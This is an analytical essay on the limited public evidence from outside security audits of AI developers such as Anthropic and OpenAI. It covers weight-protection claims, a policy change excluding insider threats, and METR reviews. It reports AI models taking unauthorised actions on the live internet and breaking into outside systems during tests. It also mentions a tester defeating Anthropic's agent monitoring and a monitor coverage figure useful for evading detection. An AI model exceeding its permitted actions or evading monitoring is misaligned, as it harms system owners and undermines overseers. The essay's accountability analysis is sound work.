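Developers publish far more about which security controls they use than about what outsiders found when they tested those controls. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined the design of its new protections, but it did not name the auditors or publish their findings. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but those reviews cover automated research and sabotage by AI models, not theft of model weights. OpenAI promised to publish a summary of its security audits, but its later posts on outside testing and stronger security controls do not include one.

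### Anthropic's activation report, statement by statement

Anthropic published a 25-page account of its ASL-3 protections when it activated them for Claude Opus 4. It wrote that third-party audits of its initial design "revealed important suggestions" for improving the controls. The audits were probably useful, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own first design. But Anthropic did not disclose when the auditors worked, what they could see, what they suggested or whether it adopted every suggestion.

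The table sorts the main statements in the report by who could check them.

| Statement | Who could check it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard that Anthropic set itself | The public | The text, which Anthropic reprinted in full |
| ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (AI management) and CSA STAR Level 2 (cloud security) certifications | The public, but only that they exist | Confirmation from the certifying bodies |
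| A SOC 2 Type 2 report | A customer under a confidentiality agreement | The report's scope, tests and deviations |
| 5.2% of staff work in security or related roles | Nobody outside; company's word | A staff list and a definition of "related" |
| More than 100 new controls | Nobody outside; company's word | A list with the date each control came into use |
| A second person approves access to the weights | Nobody outside, unless the SOC 2 audit covered it | Access logs |
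| Outside auditors examined the initial design | Nobody outside; company's word | The auditors' names, dates and findings |
| Outside partners checked the threat model | Nobody outside; company's word | The partners' names and comments |
| Expert testers simulate attacks | Nobody outside; company's word | The results, including whether anyone reached the weights |

The middle category is uncertain. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports with customers who agree to keep them confidential, but Anthropic did not state its terms in this document. A customer who obtained the report could see whether the auditor had tested the two-person rule. They would probably learn little about controls that Anthropic had only just introduced, because a Type 2 audit relies on records from a past period.

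That limitation matters because Anthropic had expected its ASL-3 audits to include a sample-based check of whether the controls worked in practice. Its account describes audits of the initial design and simulated attacks, but no such check of the new controls. Anthropic had a good reason for this in May 2025, when the controls had little history to sample, but that reason has weakened as the history has grown.

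The staffing figure is precise but hard to interpret. It is barely within the 5–10% that Anthropic had expected to need. At a company of 1,000 people, it would mean 52 employees, and if three of them turned out to do other work, the share would fall to 4.9%. The figure also measures effort rather than how well the weights are protected, and a small skilled team may protect them better than a large one.

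Anthropic wrote that the 5.2% fulfilled its "commitment to resourcing", although its policy had only stated an expectation. If that expectation counts as a commitment, the company's expectations about audits arguably should too. Anthropic also promised to increase "the frequency of engagement with external experts", but it gave no starting number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the frequency has gone up.

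### The change that excluded sophisticated insiders

Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers the protections had to stop. These are people inside the company who have standing access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

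Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For models that might help people make weapons, the company thought the danger came from many people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably, a more likely cause of this than theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

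The argument about weapons has a gap, because an employee who copied the weights could put them on the internet, where anyone with enough computing power could get them and run the model without safeguards. The number of potential thieves affects how likely a theft is, but one theft could be enough to create the large group of users that Anthropic feared. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but the changelog contains no estimate of either probability, so readers cannot judge how much more likely it is.

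The blogger thezvi raises a more general objection to changing a rule just before it applies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, he accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules but wants a much higher bar for doing so, "especially in response to a pending event", because the point of such commitments is to agree on them in advance. He was writing about capability thresholds, but the objection also applies to the insider change. The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but it leaves that possible, and an outside audit against the old text could have ruled it out.

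Suppose an auditor had tested Anthropic's systems in April 2025 and found that an engineer with access to the weights could copy them with one colleague's help. The auditor would have had a good case for recording a failure. In June, the same weakness would have been outside the standard, so the auditor could have concluded that Anthropic met its commitments even if its controls had not changed.

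A company that publishes an auditor's verdict should therefore state which version of the standard the auditor used and which attackers it left out. An outside standard such as RAND's SL3 is harder for the company to adjust, and it covers insider threats. Anthropic did announce the change and keep the old versions of its policy online, so anyone can compare them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, had already objected that two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, ultimately made the decisions about safeguards. It called for "strong third-party auditing" as a more ambitious alternative.

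### What outside reviewers have examined since

METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk documents since October 2025, and they are much more informative than the single sentence about audits in the activation report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

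In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published a separate review of each, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report. It says the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

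A named reviewer can therefore see confidential evidence, disagree with Anthropic and publish the disagreement. But the reviewers were assessing what the models might do. Anthropic included an appendix on model weight security in its Opus 4.6 report, and METR received an unredacted version, so the reviewers could read about the defences. That is a much weaker test than trying to get past them, and the public could not learn from a favourable verdict on sabotage whether a criminal gang could steal the weights.

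Outside reviewers have reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the security section too, but it had not requested any review when thezvi wrote about the report. He thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

The closest thing to a published outside security test is an attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks on it in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's interpretation of Anthropic's report for security professionals. Anthropic has fixed some of them, but the public does not know how many remain or how serious they are.

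This test was valuable because the tester attacked the system instead of reading a description of it. But the monitoring is mainly a defence against AI agents that misbehave inside the company, and it might never detect an outside thief with an engineer's password.

Anthropic's yearly procedural reviews have left less of a public record. Its policy page, last updated on 26 May 2026, lists only the internal review of the policy's first year and no results from a third-party procedural review. Anthropic never promised to publish the third party's results, so omitting them doesn't break a commitment, but readers of the page cannot tell whether the reviews took place.

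System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, report another kind of outside test. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that internal and external testers had attacked the safeguards against misuse for hacking. It concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". These safeguards control what users can get from the model through Anthropic's products, so the result is not evidence of whether a theft of the weights would succeed.

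### What Anthropic has disclosed about its weaknesses

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its own reporting in August 2026 that its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws, and wrote that no frontier developer could currently stop them. It also expected weight security to get harder because its computing power is spread across more providers, some with weaker security than others, and because a thief has more to gain as legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities close. These admissions are more credible than a claim of strong security would be, because they have no obvious commercial benefit for the company.

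The same appendix lists ten controls, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the two-person rule, for example, has exceptions. In May 2025 the company listed exceptions and bypasses among the problems it still had to reduce, and the public version does not show how much progress it has made since.

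An outside reviewer could resolve much of this without revealing anything sensitive by reading the six caveats and stating whether any of them seriously weakens the control it applies to. In its policy, Anthropic already asks reviewers of Risk Reports to judge whether redactions matter to their disagreements with the company, so this would be a small extension of existing practice.

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in the same report shows why a developer's honesty is not enough. From May 2025 until April 2026, traffic from its outside data-labelling contractors ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But it had rated the relevant risk as very low in its previous report and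 had to correct that rating.

The company had apparently believed what it published. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so an auditor who sampled those records would have found nothing wrong. Sending a test question through a contractor's account might have revealed the problem in minutes. The failure concerned misuse rather than theft, but a security control can fail in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to test the control itself as well as its records.

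Outsiders sometimes provide a check that the company did not arrange. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026 to contractors who had used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms this, so the public can compare two accounts.

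Even a member of Congress has struggled to get complete answers from Anthropic. After the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, US Representative Greg Casar asked it for details. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents it found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The second question is close to what a security auditor would want to know, but Casar's office cannot test the company's answer by letter.

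The August report moderately improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That is a fair way to read a company's account of itself. An outside security review would test that presumption.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's duty to commission security audits already applies, because it covers models that reach the High threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that level for cybersecurity. The company also announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including better encryption and protection of weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but did not mention an outside audit of the new controls.

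A longer post from November 2025 describes three ways OpenAI works with outside assessors. The assessors run their own tests of models, review OpenAI's testing methods, or try the models on tasks from their field of expertise. None of this work covers how OpenAI protects its model weights. Neither post includes the promised summary of audit findings, so a reader cannot confirm from them that an audit took place.

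OpenAI discloses more about the outside assessors who test its models than about its security auditors. It named METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among those assessors, linked to their reports and published extracts from its contracts. However, readers see only the results that OpenAI has reviewed and approved for publication.

Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promised less in the passages that METR quotes, so the public has less to check. If one of these companies published nothing about an outside audit, readers could not tell whether it had skipped the audit or kept the result private, and neither would clearly break a promise in those passages.

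### What companies could publish without helping attackers

Some security details should stay secret, because a thief might learn from a full audit report which server to attack, and publishing a list of open weaknesses would be worse. But a company could publish six basic facts about a review at little risk.

| Fact | What the public could check | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's name | Its skills, and any ties to the company | Publish it after the reviewer has handed back sensitive material |
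| Scope | Whether the review covered every system with weights | Describe types of system, without names or locations |
| Dates | Whether the company has changed its systems since | Wait until the tests are over |
| Standard | Which attackers the defences should stop, and in which version of the text | Little risk if the standard is public |
| Overall opinion | Whether the company's own claims agree with it | Leave out reasoning that points to a weakness |
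| Unresolved serious findings | Whether the number falls over time | Give the number without the systems affected |

A hypothetical company could put all of this in a short notice:

> Example Security tested our protections from 1 March to 30 April 2027 against RAND's SL3, as published in 2024. It examined every system that stores or processes the weights of our released models, but not our offices. It concluded that we do not fully meet SL3. On 30 June, two serious findings remained open.

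An attacker who read this would learn that the company had two serious weaknesses somewhere, which a competent attacker would assume about any large company. A customer or insurer would learn that an outsider had found the defences inadequate, and could ask in September whether the company had fixed the weaknesses.

The number of open findings is the most delicate of the six facts. If a flaw was so serious that even a hint of it would attract attackers, the company could delay publication until a deadline it had set in advance. The number is also easy to manipulate, because a company could press the reviewer to merge findings or call them moderate. The notice should therefore define "serious", for example as a flaw that could let someone copy the weights unnoticed, and the reviewer should approve the wording. A count of zero would be weak evidence of good security if the review's scope was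 narrow.

Companies already publish information that is more sensitive than the name of an audit firm and far more useful to a thief. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed how much of its internal AI traffic its monitors check, and for one category the share was 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. A dishonest employee could use that figure to estimate the chance of getting caught.

Contracts may be a more practical obstacle to disclosure than security. The contract extracts that OpenAI published treat "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential. A security firm that signed similar terms might need the company's permission even to describe the scope of its work, and would be asking after the company had seen the result. The original contract could instead allow the firm to publish the six facts whatever it finds.
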